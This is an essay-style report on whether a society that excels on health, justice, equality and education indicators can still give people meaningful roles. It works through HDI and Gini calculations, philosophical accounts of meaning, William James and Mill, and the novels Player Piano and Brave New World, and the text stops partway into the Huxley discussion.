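# Can a society that succeeds on health, justice, equality and education still give people meaningful roles?

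## What social indicators measure and what makes a role meaningful

Social indicators are statistics that governments, international organisations and researchers use to track how well a society is doing. The best known cover health, education, income and its distribution, and the honesty of courts and officials. In this report, "measured social goods" means the goods that these statistics track, mainly health, justice, equality and education. Most people would prefer to live in a country that scores high on them, and they have good reason to.

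Suppose a country ranked top on every social indicator. People live to 85 or beyond, study for as long as they like, have much the same income as their neighbours and trust their judges. A recurring idea in philosophy, novels and studies of the unemployed is that people also need something to do that matters, and other people who count on them to do it. A society might do well on every indicator without providing this. How likely that is, and how bad it would be, depends partly on what the indicators measure.

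### The Human Development Index

The most widely quoted measure that goes beyond national income is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It combines four numbers for each country: life expectancy at birth, the years of schooling a child can expect, the average years of schooling adults have had, and gross national income per person in dollars adjusted for local prices. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain how the index is calculated.

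UNDP starts by putting each number on a scale from 0 to 1, between a minimum and a maximum that it calls goalposts:

index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

UNDP sets the zero for life expectancy at 20 years because no country in the twentieth century had a lower figure. It sets the maximum for schooling at 18 years because that is how long it takes to reach a master's degree in most countries. For income it uses natural logarithms, because each extra dollar probably does less for a person than the one before it. Going from $5,000 to $10,000 a head adds 0.105 to the income index, the same as going from $30,000 to $60,000, and income above $75,000 a head adds nothing.

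UNDP then averages the two schooling indices into one for education and takes the geometric mean of the three results:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

A geometric mean is lower than an ordinary average when the values are unequal. A country with perfect scores for health and education and 0.5 for income gets 0.79, compared with 0.83 under an ordinary average.

Chile came 39th in the 2026 rankings. Its figures here are from El Mostrador's *Chile lidera el desarrollo humano en América Latina* (2026), and the goalposts are from the 2025 edition.

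| Indicator | Chile | Minimum | Maximum | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 81.5 | 20 | 85 | 0.946 |
| Expected years of schooling | 17.3 | 0 | 18 | 0.961 |
| Mean years of schooling | 12.2 | 0 | 15 | 0.813 |
| National income per person ($) | 29,171 | 100 | 75,000 | 0.857 |

The income index is (ln 29,171 − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100), or 5.676 / 6.620, which is 0.857. The education index is the average of 0.961 and 0.813, which is 0.887. Chile's HDI is therefore the cube root of 0.946 × 0.887 × 0.857, or 0.896. UNDP's figure is 0.897, and rounded inputs can explain the difference. The same calculation with India's figures from Jagran Josh's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) gives 0.699, and the official figure is 0.700.

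This calculation does not include how a Chilean adult spends the day. After she leaves school, she affects the result only by being alive and by adding to the country's income, if she does. A country with a life expectancy of 85, full schooling and $75,000 a head scores exactly 1, whether all its adults work at something they love or do nothing while oil wells or machines produce the income.

UNDP describes the HDI as a summary of achievements in three key dimensions, and each dimension's index as a proxy for what people are able to do and be. This would be a problem only if someone took a perfect score to mean that people had nothing left to want.

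Most of the world is still far from that point. The global HDI rose by just 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020, according to the *Human Development Report 2026* (UNDP, 2026). But the highest-scoring countries are close to the maximum. *India breaks into high human development league for the first time* (Mukherjee, 2026) lists Iceland at 0.975 and South Sudan, in last place, at 0.410.

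The 2026 report also includes a new measure, the Nature Relationship Index, on which countries with low HDI average 0.62 and countries with very high HDI average 0.61. UNDP notes that the two groups have different strengths, but their similar averages are a small example of how something people may well care about can stay flat while health, schooling and income rise a great deal.

### Equality and the rule of law

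The HDI uses national averages, so UNDP also publishes a version that accounts for inequality. If one person has an income of $10,000 and another has $40,000, their ordinary mean income is $25,000 and their geometric mean is $20,000. UNDP's measure of inequality, devised by the economist Anthony Atkinson, is 1 minus the geometric mean divided by the ordinary mean. Here that is 0.2, so UNDP would reduce the income index by 20%. It adjusts the indices for length of life and schooling in the same way. Together, these adjustments lower Chile's score from 0.897 to 0.763.

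The more familiar Gini coefficient is the average gap between each person's income and everyone's, including her own (a gap of zero), divided by twice the mean income. It is 0 when all incomes are equal and close to 1 when one person in a large population has everything. For the same two people, the average gap is $15,000 and twice the mean is $50,000, so the Gini is 0.3, or 30 on the percentage scale that statistical offices often use. Estonia is close to that. ERR News' *Estonia holds steady in UN human development rankings* gives it a coefficient of 30.5, with 21.3 percent of income going to the poorest 40 percent of people and 23.7 percent to the richest tenth.

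The Gini coefficient measures how equally income is distributed, so it is 0 both in a town of surgeons on identical salaries and in a town where everyone receives the same allowance and has nothing to do.

A prominent measure of justice is the Rule of Law Index of the World Justice Project, an advocacy group in the United States. The 2026 edition covers 143 countries and draws on more than 215,000 household surveys and 3,400 surveys of practitioners and experts, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore rises to 14th spot in global rule of law ranking* (2026). The group scores each country on eight factors: constraints on government powers, absence of corruption, open government, fundamental rights, order and security, regulatory enforcement, civil justice and criminal justice. Denmark ranked first in the 2026 edition.

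This index does touch on work. Rzeczpospolita's *Polska liderem odnowy. Wskaźnik Praworządności WJP 2026* (2026), in outlining the index's factors, lists labour rights among the fundamental rights, alongside free speech and a fair trial. But labour rights protect people who have jobs. A country could respect them perfectly and have very few jobs, or a great many pointless ones. The newspaper also mentions civic participation as one of the civil freedoms now shrinking in most countries, but people can be free to take part and not do so.

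UNDP's Gender Inequality Index probably comes closest to measuring what people do, because it includes the shares of women and men in the labour force. Those shares are meant for comparing women with men. The labour force includes anyone who has a job or is looking for one, so a night watchman at an empty warehouse counts as much as a midwife. Governments also publish other statistics, including employment rates and time-use surveys, but even these can show that a man spent four hours at a desk without showing whether anyone needed him there.

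### Healthy, equal, educated and idle

Whether this gap matters depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three groups of theories, a division that owes much to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The theories differ on how well life is going for a man who is fit, well educated and no poorer than his neighbours, but who has nothing to do all day that anyone else needs done.

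Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. By this standard, something is wrong if the man is bored and low, but not if he enjoys his swim and his television. A pleasant enough drug would cure his boredom as well as a job would. Many people are reluctant to accept this. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people the experience of, say, writing a great novel while they float in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to use it, apparently because they want to do things as well as feel as if they had done them. A hedonist can reply that they are just wary of the tank and of leaving the life they know.

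On the desire account, people do well when they get what they want. An idle man who wants nothing more than he has is therefore doing fine, but one who wants to be useful is badly off. Falsely believing that he is useful would not help him, because he wants to actually be useful. The difficulty is that people's wants adapt to their circumstances. Someone who grew up in a place where nobody needed him may never have formed the wish to be needed. Philosophers call preferences shaped by the available options adaptive preferences. Defenders of the account often appeal instead to what the man would want if he knew the alternatives well. That sounds right, but it is very hard to find out what he would want.

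According to the remaining family of theories, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Lists of these goods vary, but many include knowledge, friendship and achievement. If achievement belongs on the list, the idle man lacks something however contented he is. This is the strongest reason to worry about him, but also the hardest to defend, because it requires justifying the list and then maintaining that a contented man's life lacks something. A shorter list may also give no reason to worry. If the three dimensions of the HDI were a complete list of what is good for people, he would lack nothing.

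Researchers can test whether idleness makes people miserable. If it does, hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists all have reason to object to it. If some idle people are perfectly happy, hedonists have no objection, and desire theorists can object only by assuming that these people would want something else if they were better informed. Data on moods cannot settle the question for objective list theorists.

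### Engagement and a worthwhile object

A role is a recognised part in a shared activity, paid or unpaid, with tasks that others rely on. It is meaningful when the person who holds it has good reason to find it worth doing, because of what it contributes, the skill it takes or the people it serves. Liking the role is not enough, because a person can be wrong about what it achieves.

The American philosopher Susan Wolf has the best-known account of why meaning requires both engagement and a worthwhile object. In her view, meaning comes from being actively engaged, even gripped, by something that is in fact worth caring about. A person can do great good without this engagement and feel dead inside. Enthusiasm for something that isn't worth caring about is not enough either. Wolf takes up Richard Taylor's variation on the Greek myth of Sisyphus, in which the gods give him a passion for pushing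 boulders. He is delighted to push his boulder up the hill for ever, but his labour still achieves nothing.

Caleb Althorpe, a philosopher at Trinity College Dublin, agrees with her that belief is not enough. In Social Europe's *What is meaningful work?* (2024), he quotes Wolf's requirement that a person's life have value "recognised from a point of view other than one's own". He takes this to mean that a job must contribute to society by helping other people carry on with their lives. A salesman of deliberately defective goods fails this test whatever his salary, since the market can pay for work that does people no good. Workers must also be able to see their contribution. Althorpe cites an auditor at a large bank who said that most people there typed things into one system without knowing why. The bank was doing something useful, and presumably so were they, but they could not see it.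 He proposes giving workers a say in the big decisions, through vetoes, seats on the board or outright ownership. He refers to research that supports this, but his short article does not discuss how strong it is.

The obvious difficulty for Wolf is who decides what is worthwhile. She needs a standard beyond the person's own opinion, and people disagree sharply about whether a life of stamp collecting or of prayer would meet it. A role is easier to judge than a whole life, because it usually serves other people, who can say whether it makes a difference to them.

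### Four things besides money

Contribution is one of several things people get from work. The philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog identify four goods that money cannot buy and that people find mostly or only in work. Gheaus introduces them in Justice Everywhere's *On what we should get out of work (other than money!)* by imagining what someone would miss, apart from pay, during long unemployment.

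Excellence is the chance to get very good at something. It needs tasks hard enough to reward practice, and it is at risk whenever a machine takes over the part of a job that used to earn the credit. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call this loss the achievement gap. Social contribution, which is also Althorpe's condition, is the chance to help other people's lives go well. Community means taking part with others in an effort that they all see as shared. Recognition is the respect of friends, acquaintances and strangers.

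Excellence, contribution, community and recognition often occur together, as they might for a good nurse on a good ward, but a role can also provide some without the others. In a discussion of the list for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Danaher points out that community is possible with neither excellence nor contribution. A cheerful office that produces nothing useful would be an example. A mathematician whose theorem nobody reads has excellence but little of the other three, and a night-shift cleaner may do a great deal of good without being recognized for it.

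Gheaus and Herzog conclude that if these goods matter and people get them mainly from jobs, a labour market can distribute them unjustly even when everyone's wages are fair. Michael Sandel, the Harvard political philosopher, has a related idea, contributive justice, which Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice* describes as the positive recognition of a person's contribution and role in society. He traces much of the anger at elites to working people's sense that prestige as well as money goes to those who manage money, and not to those who make useful things. That claim about the causes of populism would need its own evidence, but neither a Gini coefficient nor a rule-of-law score would measure the kind of injustice he describes.

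One objection to treating the four grounds as equals comes from the article *Good Work*, which argues that wanting to do something for others comes first. Many people want to spend at least some of their time that way, and if their work is not otherwise bad, this may be enough to make it a real good in their lives. For someone who does not care about contributing, work will usually be a poor place to look for self-realisation, which she could pursue at home on her own terms. This seems right about many jobs, but it fits less well with a violinist who cares far more about the music than about the audience. The definition of a meaningful role above can include her because it counts skill as a ground in its own right.

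### Jobs and roles

Gheaus and Herzog write about work, and most public debate is about paid work. Some economists treat a job as the only source of purpose for most adults. The economist Daniel Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, quotes Daron Acemoglu's statement that "it is good jobs, not redistribution, that provide people with purpose". He contrasts this with the textbook model of labour supply, in which effort is simply a burden that workers put up with for a wage, and the two views can hardly both be true in general.

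History gives some reason to doubt that jobs and purpose have to go together. Aristotle thought the life of an artisan or tradesman ignoble and unfit for a citizen, and Susskind recalls a law of Thebes that shut people out of office until they had kept out of trade for ten years. The citizens who looked down on wage-earners were not idle. They had offices to fill and a city to run, which is to say that they had roles. (They also had slaves and artisans to do the rest, so nobody should take the arrangement for a model.)

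Many roles today carry no wage either, such as those of a mother with small children, a lifeboat volunteer or the treasurer of a choir. If the treasurer stops turning up, nobody pays for the hall and people ring to ask where she is. Many people with jobs, meanwhile, feel that their work lacks the substance of a role. Susskind reports that almost 40 percent of people in the UK think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world. He is wary of such surveys, and people can underrate what they do, as the bank staff perhaps did. Still, the figure casts doubt on the idea that having a job is the same as having a purpose.

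If only paid jobs can give people meaningful roles, a government facing mass unemployment has to create jobs, whether or not it needs the output. If unpaid roles can serve the same purpose, replacing the lost income might be enough, provided that those roles exist and people can find their way into them. But a job also imposes a timetable and daily company, whether or not people ask for them. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda counted both among the latent benefits of employment, and unpaid roles may provide them less well.

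### Three ways of asking people how they are

The economist Robert Shiller has argued that his profession should care less about GDP than about "the meaning of life number". Nobody has such a number, but survey researchers ask three kinds of question about wellbeing, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion.

Affective wellbeing is how people feel from hour to hour, such as whether they are cheerful, anxious, bored or in pain. Evaluative wellbeing is how people rate their lives overall, for example by scoring their satisfaction from 0 to 10. Eudaimonic wellbeing, from the Greek word for flourishing, covers meaning, purpose, autonomy and personal growth. Britain's Office for National Statistics covers all three in one short set of questions, asking people how happy they felt yesterday, how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, and to what extent they feel the things they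 do in life are worthwhile.

The same person can give different answers to questions about mood, life satisfaction and purpose. The parent of a newborn may have had a wretched day yesterday but have no doubt that what she does is worthwhile. A man who has retired early with a good pension may have had a pleasant day but doubt that what he does is worthwhile. Whole countries can also look quite different depending on which question researchers ask. So a finding that people without work are "satisfied" does not show that they have a sense of purpose. They could also lack purpose without being sad. Flourishing, which means a life going well as a whole, includes all of these as well as health, relationships and the use of one's abilities.

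The eudaimonic question is the closest of the three to Wolf's idea of meaning, but it measures only half of that idea, whether people feel that what they do is worthwhile. Sisyphus with his new passion would give himself a ten, and a clerk who never sees the people she helps might give herself a two. To find out whether either of them is right, a researcher would have to examine the work and the people it is supposed to benefit.

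## William James's week at Chautauqua

In July 1896 the American psychologist and philosopher William James spent a week at the summer assembly beside Chautauqua Lake in New York State, where thousands of people, many of them schoolteachers, came for lectures, music and religious services. The town had nearly all the measured social goods. James enjoyed his stay very much, but was then astonished at how glad he was to leave. He tried to work out why in "What Makes a Life Significant", a talk to students published in *Talks to Teachers on Psychology* (James, 1899).

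The town had good drains and no infectious disease, and visitors could row, swim, cycle or use the gymnasium. It had kindergartens, model secondary schools, a college and daily lectures by well-known men. A choir of seven hundred sang in an open-air auditorium, and the soda fountains ran constantly. James found no poverty, crime or police, and he explicitly listed equality among the town's qualities. That equality was probably due partly to who was there, since James calls the place a "middle-class paradise". He does not mention the people who cooked and washed up.

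When James left Chautauqua, he caught himself saying "Ouf! what a relief!" He wanted something savage to set the balance straight, even something as bad as an Armenian massacre. He could say this because he was far from the massacres then taking place in the Ottoman Empire. He decided that the town lacked "precipitousness", by which he meant strength, intensity and danger. He thought people want to see good fight evil and only just win, but at Chautauqua good had won so completely that no trace of the fight remained. "The moment the fruits are being merely eaten, things become ignoble," he wrote. He feared that the whole world was going the same way, because people everywhere were striving for security, intelligence, humanity and order.

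Much of James's complaint is about how Chautauqua looks to an observer, and a town can be good to live in even if it is dull to watch. He misses the sight of a struggle, and he writes about what excites "the looker-on at life".

### Struggle and ideals

On the train to Buffalo, James saw a workman high on the edge of a tall building's iron frame and realised that he had been looking for heroism in the wrong place. He had wanted battles and romance, but people were risking their lives every day on bridges, freight trains and ships and in mines, and wearing themselves out with axes and shovels. He remembered the old peasant women he had once seen on market day in Vienna, whose work in the fields kept the glittering city going. For a time he agreed with Tolstoy that the courage and patience of labouring people were what really mattered in life.

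James then decided that Tolstoy had gone too far. His evidence was an account by Walter Wyckoff, who had taken a job as an unskilled labourer pulling down buildings at West Point. The men had plenty of struggle, but Wyckoff wrote that they took no pride in the progress of the work, had no common interest with their employer, got no sense of achievement and longed for the signal to quit. The job lacked most of what Gheaus and Herzog think people want from work besides money.

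James asks what makes such a life undesirable. It cannot be the dirt, because the explorer Fridtjof Nansen got a great deal dirtier on his polar expedition and nobody thinks the worse of him. It cannot be poverty or the loss of pleasures either, because people admire missionaries for putting up with both. He concludes that most of the gang lacked an ideal, something to endure it all for beyond a meal, a beer and a bed. Wyckoff did the same work and had one. He wanted to carry through something difficult and, more than that, to understand how other people lived. (He had also chosen the work and could leave it, which must have made a good deal of difference.)

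James defines an ideal as a conscious aim that is new to the person who holds it. Keeping out of the gutter is not an ideal for a professor, but it may be the most absorbing one for somebody close to the gutter. Having ideals is not enough to make a life significant. Dreamers and drunkards have lots of them, and if ideals were enough, a college professor would lead the most significant life of all. James, a Harvard professor, thought this plainly wrong. Other people have reason to admire an ideal only when someone shows courage, goes without things or gets dirty for it.

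James concludes that a significant life needs both effort and an ideal, because neither is worth much alone. He admits that this is rather vague. His view resembles Susan Wolf's requirement that a person be actively engaged in something worthwhile, but he is much less strict about what qualifies. He thinks that nothing is ideal in itself, only for the person who holds it. A man who ruins his health building a cathedral out of matchsticks would probably pass James's test but fail Wolf's. James suggests that courage may be worth more when it serves some far-reaching task, but he does not explain how to recognise one. He also does not require anyone else to rely on the result, so a life could be significant in his sense without including a meaningful role.

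### Blindness to other people's lives

The practical lesson of the talk is tolerance. James thinks people are very bad at seeing what gives meaning to lives unlike their own, and so should be slow to call those lives empty. The poor man sees the rich man as a bank account, while the rich man pities him for duties that may give him his deepest satisfactions. Even Wyckoff, working alongside the gang, could have failed to notice that one of the men was labouring for his children or out of loyalty to his class.

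James accepts that this counts against his first reaction to Chautauqua. He says the visitors must also have had some inner stress and some real virtue that he could not see. He was there for only a week. Many of the people around him were on holiday from demanding jobs and had classes to go back to, so we can learn little from their contentment or boredom about people who have nothing else to do. James himself was there to work, and one afternoon he lectured to more than a thousand people. His week shows at most that a lively man may grow restless in a well-run resort. To find out whether people could live well in such a place, someone would have to ask those who had been there for years and had no other life to return to.

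Outsiders can also see meaning that is not there. James never spoke to the workman on the building frame, who may have felt much as Wyckoff's gang did.

The talk ends more cheerfully than it begins. James expects society to distribute its wealth differently, but he does not think this will make any "genuine vital difference" to people's lives, because they will always have the chance to combine a new ideal with their own effort. He gives no real argument for this. A society that removed most hardships, and most people's need for one another's help, might well make that chance rarer.

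He also quotes the English lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen, who imagined passengers on a ship so large that they never felt the sea. They would have a pleasant crossing and brilliant conversation, but they would never know the ocean as people in small boats had known it. Anyone who counts knowledge as good in itself could say that these passengers, though happy, had missed something. The comparison is a little unfair, because it leaves out the people who drowned in small boats.

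### Mill's question

Seventy years before James's visit, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill had imagined a similar success and found that it did not attract him. Since the age of fifteen he had wanted to be "a reformer of the world". This seemed a safe basis for his happiness, because a reformer can always make some progress and will never run out of things to reform. In the autumn of 1826, when he was 20, he asked himself whether he would feel great joy if all the changes he hoped for could happen at that instant, and according to his *Autobiography* (1873), the answer was an irrepressible "No!"

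Mill could not see how to stay interested in the means if the end had no charm. He kept working out of habit, and even wrote and gave speeches at his debating society, but afterwards he remembered almost nothing of them. He doubted that he could bear to live like this for more than a year. He blamed his education rather than the reforms. It had used praise and blame to teach him to associate pleasure with the general good, but it had also trained him to analyse everything, and he thought the analysis had dissolved that association.

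After about six months, Mill was reading the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel and reached the scene where Marmontel's father has died and left the family in distress. The boy suddenly feels that he will be everything to them and make up for all that they have lost. Mill wept, and began to recover. The scene mattered to him because it showed that he could still feel something. It is also a story about a boy taking on a role, with people who depend on him, though Mill does not make that point.

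He had several relapses, some lasting months, and came to believe that people become happy by aiming at something else, such as the happiness of others, the improvement of mankind, or an art or pursuit for its own sake. A fully reformed society would leave less to do for people who aim to improve mankind, but a cellist could still pursue music for its own sake.

Mill also worried more broadly that if reformers succeeded and everyone was free and comfortable, pleasures might no longer be pleasures without "struggle and privation" to keep them up. He found his answer in 1828 in Wordsworth's poems, which gave him a joy that had nothing to do with struggle, that everyone could share, and that every improvement in society would make richer. He came to believe in the lasting happiness of "tranquil contemplation", which is close to what James was relieved to leave behind. This is a good reply to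 the fear that life would have no more pleasure in it, but it does less for people who want to be needed, since no one relies on them to contemplate.

Mill's "No!" is weak evidence about reformed societies. He was already in what he calls "a dull state of nerves", in which things that normally pleased him no longer did, and he might have said no to almost anything. He recovered while most of the reforms were still undone. His question was also about his own happiness, not that of the people he wanted to help. A married woman who had no legal right to her own wages might have said yes at once. Mill also shaped the story long afterwards. *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness* describes how he revised the *Autobiography* and cut words that gave emotional colour to his account of his father.

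Still, part of the difficulty does not depend on James's mood. Someone whose role is to solve a problem loses that role once the problem is solved. This applies to many of the roles people find most meaningful, such as doctor, firefighter and campaigner, though it is not a reason to want the problems to continue.

### An army against nature

James returned to the subject in *The Moral Equivalent of War* (1910). He was a pacifist, but he thought military men had a valid concern about peace. An army gives its members hardship, discipline and the feeling that they are needed by something they are proud of. The socialist utopias of his day offered high wages and short hours, and he found them mawkish. A lasting peace, he wrote, "cannot be a simple pleasure-economy."

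James proposed to conscript the whole youthful population for a few years into an "army enlisted against Nature". They would go, with some choice, to coal mines, freight trains, foundries, road gangs, kitchens and fishing fleets in December. He seems to have had young men in mind, since he expected women to value them more highly afterwards. He thought rich young people would come back tougher and with healthier sympathies. The scheme would also share hard work more fairly, since some people had nothing but toil while others, no more deserving, never had any.

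The scheme fits the 1899 talk quite well. The work provides the effort, and pride in serving is supposed to provide the ideal. Because the service is temporary, nobody has to live permanently like the gang at West Point. But the pride depends on a change in public opinion that had not yet happened, and without it the conscripts would only be washing dishes under orders. James could cite no trial of the scheme, and he warned that any discussion of the subject had to be "abstract and hypothetical".

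*The military spirit and pragmatism*, a comment in The Spectator from September 1910, shows what is attractive about the plan. A young man who is tired of luxury and now goes abroad to rough it would have to drive a dust-cart instead, which is not really more disgusting and is more immediately useful. He would have a role because people would rely on him to take their rubbish away, and he would not get that from obstacles he set himself, as in a game. But he would have the role only as long as there was rubbish to collect and no better way to collect it.

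James assumed that hard work would always be necessary, because he thought the earth was "only partly hospitable" and the foundations of civilised life were permanently hard. That was a reasonable view in 1910, but machines have since taken over much of the coal-cutting, dishwashing and clothes-washing on his list. Even if floods and diseases remained as dangerous as ever, the conscripts could have nothing to do if machines dealt with these dangers better than people did. For people to have meaningful roles, the hardships that remain must include some that their own efforts help to reduce.

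If a government sent its young people to dig by hand a tunnel that a machine could dig in a week, they might get fit and make friends. But their counterfactual contribution, the difference their effort makes to the result, would be zero or negative, and they would know it. In a world with no practical problems left, there would also be no necessary toil to share out, so the argument from fairness would fail and the scheme would provide only drill.

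James has a partial reply. He points out that priests and doctors learn a strenuous sense of honour without going to war, and he hopes that people will one day feel as much pride in their country's other qualities as they now do in its victories. A nation might work very hard to have the world's best schools or orchestras, without needing a hostile planet. But he says little about how this would work. *A Call to Arms?*, an article about the essay, notes that James expects states and the virtues of their citizens to decline without imminent danger, but that he leaves others to work out what kind of unity people could have without it.

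James had earlier considered a substitute for war that needs no enemy. Waging Nonviolence's *William James' wars against war* (2010) recounts that the biographer Robert Richardson points to *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), in which James took up Thoreau's idea of voluntary poverty. People could always choose this hardship, however rich their society became, but it might not be of use to anyone else.

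## Two novels in which everyone is provided for: Player Piano and Brave New World

Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) imagines a country with something like James's army against nature, except that its members take little pride in it. Machines make nearly everything, and the government houses, insures and pays the people they have replaced, but these people lack meaningful roles. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), a world government gives everyone a job and alters people to fit their jobs and like them. Both novels give enough detail for a reader to use them as rough models and ask whether the results follow from the set-up.

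### Who has a role in Ilium

Vonnegut's Player Piano takes place in Ilium, New York, ten years after a war in which engineers learned to run factories almost without workers. When people came home from the fighting and found that machines had replaced them, many rioted, and the government jailed thousands. The managers, engineers and officials now live north of the river, near the automatic works. Almost everybody else lives south of it, in Homestead, and few people need to cross the bridge in their daily routines.

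The government sorts young people with a national test. A man in a Homestead saloon tells an engineer that 600 took it for 27 college places and that his son did not get one, but later admits that he has no son and was only baiting the engineer. Anyone who has no other income and cannot do a job better than a machine must choose between the Army and the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, whose members call themselves the Reeks and Wrecks. Bartenders, policemen, cab drivers and a few skilled craftsmen still have their old jobs because replacing them with machines would cost more.

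The society provides well for people's material needs. Taxes on machines and incomes pay the wages of the Corps, and deductions from those wages cover a house, a car, appliances and insurance for health, life and old age. "Nobody starves," says Paul Proteus, the manager of the works. Corps members can also vote and speak freely.

But this country would not rank first on every social indicator. College places are scarce, and anyone can look up a neighbour's IQ at the police station. Paul has the highest income in town, while a typical Corps member has thirty dollars of his pay left after deductions. So people in Homestead may be unhappy because they rank at the bottom as well as because they lack a role. James Lasher, the Corps chaplain who later helps lead a revolt, thinks ranking people by intelligence itself incites violence.

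### Life in Homestead

When Paul drives over the bridge, about forty Corps men are standing around a hole roughly two feet wide while one of them fills it. On another day, three men paint lane markings, twelve direct traffic and twelve rest, though hardly any cars now use the bridge. These men have wages, fixed hours and one another's company, so they get several of the latent benefits that Jahoda attributed to employment. But hardly anyone relies on their work, and one man could fill the hole without the others.

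The most telling scene in *Player Piano* is a visit to Edgar and Wanda Hagstrohm, whom officials have chosen as an average couple to show to a foreign ruler. The manager of the housing estate demonstrates a kitchen that cooks, washes and irons in seconds or minutes. The ruler's interpreter keeps asking what Wanda does with the time she saves. "Live!" says the manager, but Wanda can only think of television and the children. Her washing machine has been broken for a month, and she rather likes washing clothes in a tub because it gives her something to do.

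Afterwards Wanda tells Edgar, "Nobody needs me." She says their six-year-old daughter could run the house. Her mother and grandmother also got fat, she says, but somebody needed them. Edgar thinks he is no good to anybody either. He is having an affair and means to spend his thirty dollars on it, since almost everything else in his life comes as part of a package. Vonnegut mentions no paid job that Wanda has lost. Household machines have taken over most of her unpaid role at home, so a scheme that found work for Edgar would do little for her.

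Some people in Homestead are happier. Years ago Paul and two colleagues recorded the hand movements of a machinist, Rudy Hertz, on a loop of tape that can run any number of lathes. Rudy is proud that they chose him, but he is senile and does not understand what happened to his trade afterwards. Luke Lubbock, who belongs to several lodges, leads a parade in a turban, carrying an elephant's tusk, then takes off his costume and leans against a wall to wait for the next parade. The lodges give their members company and some recognition, though nobody outside seems to need what they do.

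Mr. Haycox, an old man who runs an antiquated farm, has none of the sheepishness that Paul often sees in the Corps. "This is what I do," he tells a visitor. The farm is almost a museum, because a former owner's will forbids any change, while a man on a tractor works the land next door. Still, the animals depend on Haycox, and Paul cannot even mend the pump after he buys the place.

The characters disagree about why people mind so much. Lasher blames their culture, saying that people learned for generations to worship competition and usefulness and then lost their chance to be useful. The rebels' manifesto blames human nature and claims that men seemingly cannot be happy "unless engaged in enterprises that make them feel useful". If Lasher is right, the distress might fade once nobody remembers the old jobs. Paul wishes it were a hundred years later, with everyone used to the change. The young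 people in the saloon give him only limited encouragement, because they do not necessarily like what they have even though they cannot remember anything else.

Paul is not content either, although he has one of the most important roles in Ilium. His work bores him or makes him queasy. He considers hiring a psychiatrist to make him docile, and later, under a truth drug, he calls the job "pointless".

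### Smashing the machines and mending them

Lasher and his friends make Paul the figurehead of a secret society and put his name to their manifesto while he is asleep. They want people to control machines again, and society to consider how each new technique would affect people's lives before introducing it.

The restored jobs would be more real than standing around a hole in the road, but, like digging a tunnel by hand, they would be needed only because a machine wasn't used. If a government banned the automatic lathe and hired a machinist, customers would depend on him for their motor shafts only because of the ban.

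The revolt fails in most cities. In Ilium, the leaders had meant to spare some of the machines, but the crowd wrecks practically everything, including the sewage plant. The leaders then decide to make the best of it by showing how well people can live with virtually no machines.

At the railway station the leaders find a crowd around a broken vending machine for Orange-O, a drink almost nobody can stomach. An engineer and a mechanic have got it working, and people are queuing for a cup. A woman points out that the sign does not light up, so the two men fix that too and move on to the ticket machine. A boy is looking for a small electric motor to build a gadget that plays the drums. The mechanic was desperately unhappy when Paul first met him, but now he is proud and smiling. The leaders drive to the roadblock and give themselves up.

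For an hour or so, the mechanic has what everyone in Homestead has been missing, a chance to use his skill on something other people want and to be applauded for it. But he is rebuilding the sort of machine that replaced him. Earlier that morning, Paul's friend Finnerty recalls being happiest when he and Paul were automating the lathes. Some of the most satisfying work in the novel puts other people out of work, much as Mill's reformer would have lost his occupation by succeeding at it.

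The crowd in Player Piano never wanted a world without machines. Freethink quotes a scene in which Paul listens to a train conductor complain and is amazed that people harmed by mechanization still believe in it. The conductor's only objection is that good designers could have made the machines do more of the human things, not that giving men's jobs to machines is unjust.

### Income can be shared out more easily than purpose

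Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, opens a column on artificial intelligence with Vonnegut's *Player Piano*. Frey (2026), in *Life Matters*, distinguishes happiness, by which he mostly means life satisfaction, from meaning. Automation should make people richer on average, and richer people tend to rate their lives more highly, so he thinks the problem of happiness is one of redistributing income. Meaning does not follow income in the same way, because work also gives people structure, belonging, status and a sense of contribution, which he says "cannot easily be redistributed". He adds that losing a job harms people's mental health even when their income is fully replaced.

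The Hagstrohms' kitchen helps to explain why. A tax office can take a hundred dollars from Paul and give it to Edgar, who can spend it just as well. It cannot transfer people's dependence on Paul in the same way, because Edgar will be needed only if others need him to do something. Governments can spread some of the needed work among more people by splitting jobs or shortening hours, so "not easily" seems about right.

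Many of Vonnegut's displaced people have jobs, although Frey says they have "nothing to do". Their having jobs makes the novel more useful to Frey's argument. The government in Ilium has already tried to give people work as well as money, and the work provides wages and a timetable but no way to contribute.

His own answer is "meaning infrastructure", his term for the institutions through which people find roles and recognition. He thinks these institutions last when people earn prestige through performance, gaining a say by turning up reliably and respect by mastering a craft. Luke's lodges suggest how this can go wrong, since his place at the head of the parade seems to depend mainly on his costume.

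The Financial Times column *The dystopian fantasy of uselessness* is more cheerful. It calls it a fallacy that people must be the best at an activity for it to be meaningful. The columnist has run marathons without expecting to win, and Go is still immensely popular ten years after a computer beat the champion Lee Se-dol. This is a fair reply to someone who minds losing to a machine, but Wanda would not care if the washer were better at laundry than she is, provided that somebody still needed her.

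### Fitting people to their jobs

People in the lower castes of Huxley's World State are unlikely to complain as Wanda does. The government grows people in bottles and sorts them into castes, from the clever Alphas down to the Epsilons, whom it makes dim enough for the dullest work. It then conditions each caste to like its work. In chapter 16 of *Brave New World*, Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, defends this system to John, an outsider known as the Savage. People are safe, well off and never ill, Mond says, and "they never want what they can't get". If anything goes wrong, they take a drug called soma.

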